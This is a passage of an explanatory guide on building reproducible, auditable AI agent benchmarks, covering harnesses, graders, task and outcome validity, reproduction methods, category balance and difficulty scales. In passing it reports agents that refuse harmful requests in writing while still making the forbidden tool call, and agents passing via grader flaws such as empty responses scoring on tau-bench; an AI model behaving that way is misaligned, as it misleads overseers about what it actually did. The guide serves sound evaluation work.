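# How to design an AI agent benchmark that others can reproduce and audit

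## What an agent benchmark consists of and what can make its score wrong

An agent benchmark gives an AI system tasks to carry out in a prepared environment, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a calendar program, and scores what the system did. The system under test, called the agent, is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions. Well-known examples are SWE-bench Verified, where agents repair reported faults in open-source software; WebArena and OSWorld, where they operate websites and desktop programs; and τ-bench, where they serve simulated airline and retail customers. AI companies quote the scores when they release models, and researchers use them to track progress.

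Those uses assume that the scores are right, but *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. The paper describes a score as the output of a pipeline rather than a direct observation of capability. An error can enter at any stage of that pipeline, so it helps to follow a single task through it.

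### One task, from instruction to score

A hypothetical benchmark for an office assistant has 120 tasks. One instruction is, "Move Thursday's budget review to Friday at 10:00 and tell the attendees."

The builders supply an *environment* in which the agent carries out the instruction. Here it is a container (a sealed, disposable copy of a small computer system) with a calendar, a mail server and an address book. The calendar lists the budget review and its three attendees. The clock always starts on the same Tuesday morning, so "Thursday" always means the same date. The instruction, the environment and a way to check the result make up the *task*.

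A language model by itself only produces text. The *agent harness* (often called a "scaffold") is the software around the model that turns its text into actions. It gives the model the instruction and a list of tools. It then runs any tool call in the model's reply, adds the result to the model's input, and repeats these steps until the model stops or hits a limit. For example, the model might search the calendar for "budget review", read the list of attendees, change the start time, send three emails and finish with the words "Done, everyone has been told." That single attempt, from start to finish, is a *trial*. The record of every message, tool call and result in it is the *trace*.

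The next component is the *grader*, the code or model that decides whether the agent did the task. It should check the outcome rather than rely on the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The grader for the meeting task therefore checks the calendar and the mailboxes to verify that the review now starts on Friday at 10:00, that the Thursday slot is empty, and that each attendee has received a message. This is a *deterministic grader* because it always gives the same verdict on the same final state. For matters such as the tone of the emails, the builders might use a second language model as a *model judge* instead.

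The *evaluation harness* starts a fresh container for each of the 120 tasks, gives the agent its instruction, calls the grader at the end and collects the verdicts. If 78 trials pass, the score is 65%.

An evaluation harness wraps an agent to run it against tasks, while an agent harness wraps a model to make it act, according to Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) in *Harness Engineering*. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces the word to software testing, where a test harness is the set of scripts and stand-in components that runs a program under controlled conditions. The evaluation harness descends from that. The agent harness is part of what the benchmark measures, so changing it changes the agent being tested. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that one model scored 45.9% and 55.4% on the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro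 under two agent harnesses. The evaluation harness is part of the measuring instrument, and changing it changes how the agent is measured.

### Why the agent's answer is not enough to recheck the score

To recheck a score on a question-and-answer test, an outsider needs the question, the answer key and the model's response. If the key lists C and the model answered C, the model earns the point. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) describes how the same LLaMA-65B model scored 63.7 under one evaluation program and 48.8 under another on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. It notes that neither program's maintainers published the prompts and outputs that would let a third party recompute the scores.

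The meeting task has no such shortcut. An agent could write "Done, everyone has been told" whether it sent three emails, two, or none. To recheck the verdict, an outsider needs the state of the calendar and the mailboxes at both the start and the end of the trial. Without the starting state, they can't tell whether the agent moved the right meeting.

Agents sometimes refuse a harmful request in writing but make the forbidden tool call anyway. Masters and colleagues re-examined the published records of GAP, a benchmark that tests whether agents refuse harmful requests. Of 4,855 responses whose text was labeled "safe", 1,002 came with a forbidden tool call, and in 997 of those the agent had refused in writing. An agent can also fail a trial despite giving a correct answer. In *BTS-AgentBench*, Kim and Lee (2026) gave agents questions about sensor records from buildings and examined 216 failed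 trials. In 123 of them, the final answer passed its check but the agent failed on something else, such as querying the wrong sensor or skipping a required step.

The evidence behind an agent's score is bulky. Masters and colleagues want the published record to include the task, the environment's set-up, the agent's actions, what the environment returned, the files the agent produced, the timing, and how the trial ended, including crashes. When the record leaves some of this out, some verdicts can't be checked. Dong and colleagues had to label 5 of their 150 trials "unclear" for this reason, even though they had picked trials with unusually full records.

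### Two links between ability and reported success

People read a benchmark score as a statement about ability. That reading depends on a chain with two links, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out as a pair of equivalences:

the agent has the ability ⇔ the agent completes the task ⇔ the grader reports success

*Task validity* means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent did the task. Both are harder to achieve in agent benchmarks than in multiple-choice tests, because the builders must set up a whole environment correctly and because the result is open-ended, such as a set of emails or a change to a program, rather than a single letter.

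If the address book in the meeting task has no entry for one attendee, no agent can write to her, however good it is at scheduling. The grader correctly records a failure, since she never heard about the change. But the task lacks validity, because the failure gives no information about the agent.

If the address book works but the grader counts the emails without reading them, an agent can pass the trial by moving the meeting and sending three blank messages, even though nobody learns the new time. This verdict is a *false pass*, and it violates outcome validity. The opposite error is a *false fail*, in which the grader rejects a completed task.

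The wrong verdicts that Dong and colleagues found fall into the same two groups. Sixteen of the 150 trials (10.7%) were false fails. In one, a WebArena agent correctly listed the five book recommendations that the task required, but the answer check rejected them. Seven more trials (4.7%) had broken tasks, including an OSWorld task that required the battery percentage of a virtual machine with no battery data. The mix varied by benchmark. All five wrong verdicts in the WebArena sample were false fails, which better graders would have reduced. In the sample from AssistantBench, where agents work on the live web, all five came from broken tasks, and the causes included dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls, which better graders would not have fixed.

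The sample contained only recorded failures, so it could not reveal any false passes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found them in SWE-bench Verified, which accepts a repair if it passes a set of software tests. In that work, agents passed without a correct repair on 5.2% of the tasks.

A flaw in τ-bench shows that the two links can be hard to tell apart. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts the task as done if the database is unchanged at the end. An agent that returns only empty responses therefore scores 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Zhu and colleagues list the flaw under both headings. If "done" means leaving the database unchanged, the task requires no ability, so it fails on task validity. But if the agent has to recognise that the rules forbid the change,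 the grader was wrong to pass an agent that never did so. Nobody can settle whether the task or the grader needs repair until the builders write down what counts as done.

False passes and false fails can cancel out in the total score. Suppose an agent completes 78 of the 120 office tasks, and the grader produces six false passes and six false fails. The reported score is still the correct 65%, even though twelve verdicts are wrong. A second agent that completes just as many tasks but works differently, for example by notifying attendees through calendar invitations rather than email, might get the six false fails without the false passes. It would then score 60%, five points below an equally able agent.

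### Three ways to reproduce a score

Scientists use "reproduce" and "replicate" in conflicting ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting them from newly collected data. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) documents that others swap the two words or treat them as one. The National Academies' definitions also fit agent benchmarks awkwardly, because running the same code again produces new trials, which are new data. It is safer to use plain names for what people do.

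| | What stays the same | What someone does again | Where a mismatch may come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading | Saved traces, final states and grader | The verdicts and the total | Missing records, an undeclared scoring rule, a grader that varies |
| Rerunning | Agent, tasks, environments and all released code | The trials | Chance, a changed model, an unrecorded setting |
| Rebuilding | The written description | The software, then the trials | A gap in the description, a bug in either version |

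Regrading the published records takes few resources because nobody has to run the agent again. With a deterministic grader, the new score should match the published one exactly, or close to what the National Academies call "near bitwise agreement". A match shows that the published score follows from the published records, but it doesn't show whether the agent would do as well if it were run again or whether the grader is accurate.

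Applying a different grader to saved records can show how much a score depends on the grader. Masters and colleagues did this with several public archives. On HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA (science questions), alternative scoring rules moved the results by only 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points. On τ-bench, graders that compared the agent's tool calls and graders that compared the final database differed by 16.9 points. That was enough to reverse the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the agents' behaviour was identical. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, can apply a new scorer to a saved log and by default keeps the old scores beside the new ones, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*. But a new grader can only use what was recorded. If the trace of the meeting task omitted the final calendar, the grader could do little more than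 count tool calls.

Rerunning the benchmark costs more, and readers should not expect the results to match exactly. A fixed environment responds identically to identical actions, but the model may not repeat its actions. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of web tasks with fixed starting states, attributes the remaining variation to random sampling of the model's output and changes in the service that hosts the model. If an agent completes a given task three times in four, two separate trials of it will disagree with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25, or 37.5%. The total score varies less than the result on a single task. If someone else gets 64% where the builders got 65%, that is good evidence that the released package is complete and that the original result did not depend on one machine or one lucky run. It is not evidence that the graders are correct, because the rerun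 uses the same graders and repeats any bugs in them.

Rebuilding means writing the test anew from its description. Desai and colleagues rank this kind of check above one that reuses the original code, because the person rebuilding the test has to work through every step of the design and is more likely to find a flaw. If the two versions agree, the result does not depend on a quirk of the original code, though both versions will share any mistake in the description. Disagreement takes longer to interpret. *scbench inspect evals*, which describes moving a benchmark into Inspect, gives a typical example. The original allowed 100 steps, each consisting of a model reply and an observation from the environment. The new version allowed 100 messages and counted both, which roughly halved the agent's turns and hurt long analyses first. Neither limit was a mistake, but a description of the limit has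 to state what is being counted as well as the number.

Builders can also have one component rebuilt separately. Kim and Lee checked all 89 test tasks in their main release by recomputing the reference answers from the raw sensor records. This guards against errors in the answer key that regrading would repeat.

### Why a perfectly repeatable score can still be wrong

All three kinds of reproduction compare one result with another, not with what the agent did for the person who gave the instruction. The empty-response agent scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks whether someone regrades its traces, reruns it, or rebuilds the benchmark with the same definition of success. A deterministic grader also gives the same false fail every time. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, found a loophole in the airline's policy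 that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) warns that running the same code on the same data makes the same result more likely, but that the result "might still be wrong". Desai and colleagues describe a 2017 study that reported 91% accuracy at identifying suicidal thoughts from brain scans. Its authors had shared their code and some of the data. Two other researchers read the analysis closely and found that information from the test data had leaked into the choice of features, an error that rerunning the code would not have revealed. The 91% was a substantial overestimate, and the paper was retracted.

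A person, or at least an independent judge, can expose such errors by comparing the instruction with the trace and the final state and deciding afresh whether the agent did the task. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two language models from different vendors read all 150 trials, and two groups of people separately reviewed 104 of them, including every trial on which the models disagreed. Such a review is slow and is possible only if the benchmark's builders have kept the traces and final states.

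Benchmark builders have to plan from the start for how the benchmark will be checked. They choose what to measure, assign difficulty levels, package the tasks, write the graders, and test tasks and graders together before any score counts. Then they run agents, decide what to publish, and keep auditing and correcting the benchmark as long as people rely on it.

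## Choosing what to measure and spreading tasks across categories

The choice of tasks depends on the claim the score is meant to support. A benchmark meant to show that an agent can reschedule meetings should contain only calendar changes, but one meant to show that it can do an office assistant's routine work should also cover email, contact records and looking things up. A company that wants to know whether the agent could have handled last year's requests to its own assistants can take those requests from its records, including the dull and badly worded ones. The *population* of tasks for a claim is all the tasks that would count as evidence for or against it, and a benchmark is a sample from that population.

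*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score supports the claim people make with it. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers try to measure traits, such as personality, that they can't observe directly. Task validity and outcome validity apply to individual tasks, but construct validity also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. A benchmark of 120 rescheduling tasks could have clear instructions and flawless graders and still give no evidence that an agent can answer an email.

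The office benchmark is meant to measure routine assistant work, defined as requests that a person could complete in one sitting with a calendar, a mailbox and an address book. It excludes phone calls, purchases and anything that takes several days. From this definition, readers can tell that a score of 65% doesn't measure how well an agent books travel.

Many benchmark builders are less explicit about what they measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks, published between 2018 and 2024 at six conferences on machine learning and language technology. A keyword search and screening by a language model narrowed 46,114 papers to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected the 445. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions concerned a contested notion such as "harmlessness".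 Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

Many papers chose tasks for convenience. In 12.3% of them, all the tasks came from datasets that were easy to get, and in another 27.0% some did. Only 17.1% used random sampling for even part of the set. Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator, to illustrate the problem. The examiners choose numbers that suit hand arithmetic, so a model's score would not predict its performance with larger ones. The percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same 46 papers reached an agreement of only 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

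### Sorting the population into categories

Without a plan, the office benchmark would probably fill up with calendar tasks, because they are easy to invent and a program can grade them by comparing two times. Builders can guard against this by listing the categories before they write any tasks. Records of real requests are the best source for the list. If there are none, builders can interview people who do the work.

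Anthropic recommends that teams testing their own agent start from the checks they already run by hand, their bug tracker and their support queue. It considers 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures a good start. Such a set suits a team that wants to fix its product, but its score does not estimate how often the agent succeeds in ordinary use, because the tasks are all requests that once went wrong.

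The office builders settle on four categories: scheduling, correspondence, contact records and finding information. Many requests fit more than one category, so the builders need a rule that puts each task in exactly one. They sort each task by the change or answer the user mainly wants. The budget-review task therefore counts as scheduling, even though the agent must also send three emails. If the builders left the rule unwritten, two people would sort the same tasks differently, and an auditor could not recompute the category scores.

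A category with a sensible name may not measure anything distinct. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, though they should have produced similar rankings. Benchmarks of capabilities such as knowledge and reasoning agreed about as much across concepts as within them, when they should have agreed less across concepts. The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

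All 56 benchmarks used single questions and answers, so the findings may not apply to agents, but the same method can be used. Once several agents have run, the builders can compare their rankings across categories. If the agents always rank in the same order on scheduling and correspondence, scoring the two separately adds little, although with only three or four agents a match could easily be chance.

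The same study found that benchmarks with the same scoring format sometimes agreed with each other more than benchmarks of the same concept did. If a model judge grades all the correspondence tasks and a database check grades all the scheduling tasks, a difference in scores between the two categories may come from the graders. Using both kinds of grader within a category, where the tasks allow it, makes this easier to detect.

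### Two averages from the same results

Suppose the builders had not planned the numbers, and their first draft contained 60 scheduling tasks but only 10 that involve finding information. Two agents try all 120 tasks:

| Category | Tasks | Agent A completes | Agent B completes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 60 | 48 (80%) | 36 (60%) |
| Correspondence | 30 | 15 (50%) | 18 (60%) |
| Contact records | 20 | 8 (40%) | 12 (60%) |
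| Finding information | 10 | 1 (10%) | 6 (60%) |
| Average over tasks | 120 | 72 (60%) | 72 (60%) |
| Average over categories | | 45% | 60% |

Both agents completed 72 of the 120 tasks, so they tie at 60% in the average over tasks. Scheduling gets half the weight in that average because half the tasks are scheduling tasks. The average over categories gives each category a quarter of the weight, so agent A scores (80 + 50 + 40 + 10) / 4 = 45%, fifteen percentage points behind agent B.

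Which average to quote depends on the claim. If the benchmark's mix of tasks matches real use, with half of all requests about scheduling, then 60% estimates how often either agent would succeed in use. For a claim about the whole range of an assistant's work, 45% against 60% is the better summary. Anyone choosing between the agents should also look at the separate category scores, because neither average shows that agent A can hardly find information. That finding is itself uncertain because it rests on only ten tasks, and scores based on so few tasks need error bars.

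If most of the draft's scheduling tasks happen to be easy and most of its information tasks hard, agent A's scores of 80% and 10% may reflect difficulty more than category. The builders therefore plan ten tasks for each combination of the four categories and three difficulty levels, which gives 30 tasks per category, 40 per level and 120 in all. As long as the levels mean the same thing in every category, a category can no longer look hard just because it received the hard tasks.

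When each category has the same number of tasks, the two averages are equal. If the agents kept their success rates in each category, A would complete 24 + 15 + 12 + 3 = 54 tasks, or 45%, and B would again complete 72.

### Equal numbers or real-world proportions

Giving each category the same number of tasks suits a benchmark meant to show an agent's strengths and weaknesses, because every category then gets a usable score. Terminal Bench Pro, a benchmark of command-line work, has 400 tasks, with 50 in each of eight domains. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Let It Flow* that they read discussions in GitHub issue forums, identified the domains in which users' questions cluster, and had experts write tasks for each.

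They criticized the older Terminal-Bench for having only 80 and 89 tasks in its two versions and for leaving some domains nearly empty, with one task in games and three in machine learning. When a domain has one task, an agent's score there after a single trial is either 0% or 100%. Categories can end up this thin whenever builders accept whatever tasks contributors send, because contributors write about what they know and enjoy. An open call can still work if the builders publish the table of cells first and stop accepting tasks for a cell once it is full.

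In *AgentHarm*, a benchmark of harmful requests, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) also used equal numbers, with ten base tasks in each of eleven categories, from fraud to harassment. They kept the tasks fairly simple so that they could cover this many categories, whereas specialised agent benchmarks of the time often had only 10 to 30 complex tasks in a single domain. Refusals and performance varied by category, which a benchmark covering only fraud could not have shown.

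With equal numbers of tasks per category, however, the weights depend on how the builders divide up the categories. If the builders of the office benchmark split scheduling into "moving meetings" and "arranging new meetings", scheduling would have two of five categories, and its weight would rise from 25% to 40% without any change in what assistants do. An even spread also doesn't reflect demand. Terminal Bench Pro takes its domains from users' discussions but gives each the same number of tasks, so games count as much as debugging even if people ask about one more than the other.

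Matching the number of tasks in each category to its share of real use avoids this problem. If the tasks are a random sample of real requests, the unweighted percentage of completed tasks estimates the success rate in use, which is what a buyer wants to know. But the builders need good usage data, and the proportions go out of date as people learn what to ask an agent for. The set will also contain very few rare requests, even when mistakes in them would be serious.

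Builders who have usage data can collect equal numbers and apply the real proportions when they report the total. Suppose real requests follow the shares in the first draft: 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12. Agent A's weighted score in the new design is then

80 × 1/2 + 50 × 1/4 + 40 × 1/6 + 10 × 1/12 = 60%

so the same 120 tasks provide both the 45% and the 60%. In exchange, 30 scheduling tasks now carry half of the weighted total, and a lucky or unlucky result on one of them moves it twice as much as it would move the equal-weight average. The builders should publish the weights and choose them before any agent runs, because someone who has seen the results can choose weights that favour a particular agent.

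### Coverage inside a category

The tasks in a full cell can still vary very little. "Move Thursday's budget review to Friday" and "Move Monday's design meeting to Tuesday" name different meetings and days, but both require the agent to search the calendar, change an event and send emails. An agent that can do one can almost certainly do the other. If all ten tasks in a cell follow this pattern, agents tend to pass or fail them together, so the ten tasks provide little more information than one.

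Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, measure this kind of repetition by each task's tool sequence, the ordered list of tools in its reference solution (a known procedure that solves the task). In a corrected version of τ²-bench, they found only 30 distinct sequences among the 50 airline tasks and 75 among the 114 retail tasks. They attribute such gaps to the usual practice of inventing a task's story before deriving its tool calls.

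Their method, TASTE, reverses this order. It first generates tool sequences with a simple statistical model that chooses each tool by looking at the previous two. A language model judges whether a realistic request could lead to each sequence, and the program counts which tools follow which in the plausible and the implausible ones. The chance of choosing a tool next is roughly proportional to

(how often it follows these two tools in plausible sequences) / (how often it follows them in implausible sequences)

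This steers the generator away from patterns such as changing a reservation after cancelling it. After 3,000 rounds on the airline tools, 86.7% of its sequences passed the plausibility check, compared with 6.7% of sequences made by picking tools at random.

TASTE then draws 2,000 different sequences, sorts them by similarity into as many groups as the benchmark needs tasks, and keeps the most central sequence of each group. It measures how different two sequences are by adding up the edits that turn one into the other. Inserting or deleting a tool counts as 1. Replacing a tool counts as 0.33 if the new one does a similar job, 0.66 if both tools only read data or both change it, and 1 otherwise. Finally, language models write a request and database records to fit each chosen sequence, and the program checks that the task works.

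Each of the 50 new airline tasks had a different tool sequence, and the number of distinct pairs of consecutive tools rose from 20 to 133. Much of that increase occurred because the average sequence grew from 2.84 to 11.36 tools, and longer sequences contain more pairs. As a share of all pairs, distinct pairs rose only from 0.20 to 0.26 in the airline tasks and fell from 0.15 to 0.12 in retail. The gain is clearer for runs of three tools, where the distinct share rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in airline and from 0.27 to 0.42 in retail.

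Keren and colleagues also compared 100 sequences from TASTE with 100 that the model GPT-6 Luna wrote when asked directly, holding length constant. TASTE produced 68 distinct sequences and GPT-6 Luna produced 56, although GPT-6 Luna used the individual tools more evenly. They did not check whether the sequences in this comparison were plausible.

Agents scored lower on most of the new tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, fell from 82% to 56% on the airline set when GPT-5.2 played the customer. But TASTE is also designed to make tasks harder, so the drop doesn't show the effect of broader coverage alone.

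Builders who write tasks by hand can still use the distance measure to find near-duplicates. The two requests to move a meeting have a distance of 0. Cancelling the meeting instead of moving it replaces one data-changing tool with another and gives a distance of 0.66. Someone should read each close pair before deleting anything, because the measure ignores content. If Thursday's calendar has two budget reviews and the agent must work out which one the user means, the task may use the same tools as the simple version but require more judgment. A task can also have several correct solutions. When Keren and colleagues took the shortest successful run for each of the original airline tasks, they found 40 distinct sequences, compared with 30 in the reference solutions.

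When tool names reveal little about the work, benchmark designers can measure coverage of skills instead. A data-science agent may do all its work by running Python, so its tool sequence would be "run code" again and again. For *AgenticDataBench*, Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had a language model break 6,510 solutions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into 29,602 steps. They grouped similar steps and had experts review the result, a list of 433 skills such as "Handling Missing Data".

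The skill list then guided the choice of tasks. Experts at the financial technology company Ant Group had collected 600 tasks from its business, many of which repeated the same operations on different data. The program repeatedly picked the task that added the most uncovered skills, until no remaining task added any. Experts then revised the selection, which left 102 tasks. The researchers generated another 242 for ten areas in which they had data but no tasks. They drew skills at random for these tasks and lowered a skill's odds each time it was drawn. The full set of 344 tasks covers all 433 skills.

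This kind of selection leaves out most of the routine work, because a common operation needs only a few tasks to count as covered. The score therefore no longer estimates success on the company's ordinary workload, but the results are more detailed. The best combination of model and agent harness scored 48.8% overall, but 74.0% on monitoring loan risk and 23.3% on real-estate data. Sun and colleagues also report scores for individual skills, which are less certain because a language model decides which skill caused each failure.

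### Balancing what the prompts ask for

Language models are also sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so Bean and colleagues recommend repeating a question in different words, which human exams rarely do. The budget-review request could also read, "Something's come up on Thursday. Could the budget people meet on Friday at 10 instead? Please let them know." If an agent handles one version and fails the other, that is evidence that it is unreliable on this task.

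Rewording a task does not create a new one, however. Three versions of 120 tasks make 360 prompts, but the benchmark still covers 120 situations. Similarly, AgentHarm's 440 tasks are variants of 110 base tasks, each of which appears in a detailed and an open-ended form, with and without a hint about which tool to use first. Builders should report both the number of prompts and the number of base tasks, so that readers don't mistake the first for the number of independent tasks.

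The task set also needs both requests that an agent should carry out and requests that it should refuse. Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization" and advises testing both where a behaviour should occur and where it should not. If every task is a harmful request and refusal is the only way to pass, an agent that refuses everything scores 100%. An agent that would carry out any order, including a harmful one, loses no points for this when every task is harmless. Tuning an agent to either benchmark would make it worse in a way the score doesn't show.

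AgentHarm pairs each harmful request with a similar harmless one. In the harmful version of one pair, the agent has to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. In the harmless version, it has to find the consulate's official website and report a lost passport by email. Comparing the results helps to explain a low score on the harmful version. An agent that reports the lost passport but doesn't order the fake one is probably refusing, whereas an agent that fails at both may just be unable to find a website and send an email.

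*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports refusal rates separately for AgentHarm's harmful tasks, where higher is better, and its harmless tasks, where lower is better. A single combined rate would hide the difference between an agent that judges each request and one that refuses at random.

The passport requests differ in more than their harmfulness, and an agent could tell them apart by the words "dark web" alone. *AgentBoundary* (2026) is stricter, keeping the tools, starting state and available actions the same and changing only the facts that determine whether the action is allowed. In the office benchmark, both halves of a pair could use the instruction "Send Dana the salary list." In both environments, a company policy in the mailbox restricts salary data to payroll staff, but the address book lists Dana as the head of payroll in one and as an outside contractor in the other.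 The agent has to look Dana up to respond correctly.

Impossible requests can be paired with possible ones in the same way. For example, the user asks the agent to move the budget review to Friday at 10:00 with all three attendees, but in one version an attendee is on leave that day. In that version, the agent should leave the meeting where it is and tell the user why. The task has to require the explanation, or an agent that does nothing would pass, as happens on τ-bench's airline tasks.

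The office builders reserve two of the ten tasks in each cell for such a pair. That makes 12 pairs, six with a forbidden request and six with an impossible one, so the agent should carry out 108 of the 120 tasks and decline 12. An agent that declines everything, with a suitable explanation, passes 12 tasks and scores 10% overall. An agent that can do all the office work but never declines passes 108 and scores 90%, so its fault is barely visible in the overall score. On the 24 paired tasks alone, both agents score 50%. If a pair counts as solved only when the agent gets both halves right, both score 0 out of 12.

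## Assigning difficulty levels

The plan for the office benchmark has 40 tasks at each of three difficulty levels, so its builders need a rule for assigning each task to a level. The rule has to mean the same thing for a calendar change as for an email, and an auditor must be able to apply it as well as the builders can.

| Measure | Procedure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's label | The author or an editor picks "easy", "medium" or "hard" | A minute per task | One person's "medium" is another's "hard" |
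| Steps and tools | Someone counts them in the reference solution | Very little once the solution exists | A long task can be routine and a short one subtle |
| Structure and interaction | Builders also list obstacles, such as a vague request or misleading records | Some design work per task | An obstacle can make the task unsolvable |
| Human time | Skilled people do the task, or estimate how long it would take | Minutes to days of paid work per task | Some work is slow for people and quick for agents |
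| Pass rate | Several agents attempt the task | Many trials | A broken task looks like a hard one |

### Labels, steps and obstacles

Task authors know the solution before they judge how hard it is to find, so their difficulty labels tend to be unreliable. Having two people label each task independently at least shows how often they agree.

GAIA, a 2023 benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants, based its levels on the number of steps and tools its annotators used to answer each question. Level 1 questions generally needed at most one tool and no more than five steps. Level 2 questions took roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools, and level 3 questions could take any number of steps and tools. These counts describe how a person with a browser worked in 2023, whereas an agent that writes a short program can do ten lookups in a single action.

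Counts also don't measure how much thought each step takes. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark for finance agents, compared each query's number of grading criteria with its judged difficulty. The rank correlation was 0.712, so the count explained about half of the variation in difficulty rank (0.712² ≈ 0.51).

Two reasonable difficulty scales can rate the same tasks quite differently. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), a benchmark of workplace tasks for coding agents, publishes two scales for its 80 programming tasks. Its editors rated 7 tasks easy, 31 medium and 42 hard. A separate scale from L2 to L5, which grades the size and complexity of the code repository, has 4 tasks at L2, 27 at L3, 40 at L4 and 9 at L5. The top level contains more than half the tasks on the first scale and about a ninth on the second. Counting both L4 and L5 as hard brings the second scale's totals to 4, 27 and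 49, which are closer to the editors' totals, but at least seven tasks would still be rated differently on the two scales.

The difficulty scales can disagree about the same task. In one task, a product manager wants to know which version of a checkout page sold more, without counting purchases made long afterward. The editors rate this task as hard. The agent has to notice that it needs a cut-off for late purchases, and that has little to do with the size of the repository. Readers need to know which scale a report uses to interpret a claim that an agent "solves 60% of hard tasks".

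Keren and colleagues distinguish *structural difficulty*, such as the number of tool calls in the reference solution and whether they change data, from *interaction difficulty*, which comes from an ambiguous request, confusing records or an uncooperative user. Their method, TASTE, first writes a plain version of each task. To confirm that the task can be solved, an agent must then solve it with hints, which are the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details blanked out. TASTE then adds obstacles, such as a fully booked flight on the route the customer wants.

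Builders who write tasks by hand can work in the same order. They could first check the plain budget-review task, then put a second budget review on Thursday's calendar and make the request vaguer. If an agent passes the plain version and fails the harder one, the added difficulty is the likely cause. The reference solution has to pass again after every change, because the task may have become impossible.

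Leaving information out of the request is the easiest way to make a task harder, but it often produces a bad task. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) describes task writers who start with a prompt that works and remove words until the agent fails. Many of the resulting tasks are trivial when specified properly. Tencent's benchmark also leaves out file names, formats and edge cases, but it does so because colleagues omit these details when they ask for something, and the agent has to recover them from the workspace.

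Leaving details out of a request makes a task harder, but the task is still fair if a careful person in the same environment could work out what is missing. For example, the user might ask to move "the budget review" when the calendar has two, and an email shows which one the user runs. If nothing in the environment distinguishes the two meetings, the task is broken, unless the grader accepts a question to the user as the right response.

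### Human time

The time a person needs to complete a task measures difficulty equally well for calendars, emails and code. The easiest way to get this time is to ask people to estimate it. For SWE-bench Verified, software engineers estimated whether each repair would take an experienced colleague less than 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or longer. They estimated that only 45 of the 500 tasks would take more than an hour, which leaves little room to measure progress on long repairs.

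Cybench, a benchmark of 40 problems from hacking competitions, rates each problem's difficulty by its *first-solve time*, the time the first team in the original competition took to solve it. These times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours, and the competitions had already recorded them, so no new measurements were needed. But they reflect the fastest of many teams rather than a typical expert, and they include any hours the teams spent asleep or on other problems.

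METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses human time to rate agents as well as tasks. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them, estimates the time for tasks without a measurement, and fits a curve that shows how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent may take far less time. The January 2026 version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. Once an agent solves most of those 31, its time horizon can no longer be estimated precisely.

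Adding longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, discusses adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists do every task would take 3,200 hours (2 × 50 × 32) and, by the essay's estimate, cost more than a million dollars.

Timing people on the office benchmark takes much less work. If typical tasks in the three levels take 3, 10 and 30 minutes, one person needs 40 × (3 + 10 + 30) = 1,720 minutes to do all 120, and two people need a combined total of about 57 hours. The builders choose this method and put tasks that take less than 5 minutes on average in level 1, those that take 5 to 15 minutes in level 2, and longer ones in level 3. Timing people also helps the builders find faults in the tasks, because a person who gets stuck can explain why.

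The time a person needs for a task is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for an agent. Copying 200 phone numbers from emails into the address book might take a person an hour, but an agent could do it with one short program. An agent's results on the longest tasks may therefore depend on how many of them are repetitive in this way.

### Pass rates and the item response model

Builders can also measure difficulty directly, by how often agents fail. The raw failure rate depends on which agents happened to run, however. A task that six out of ten weak agents fail may be easier than one that three out of ten strong agents fail. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the abilities of the agents and the difficulties of the tasks together. In a common version, the probability that an agent completes a task is

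P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

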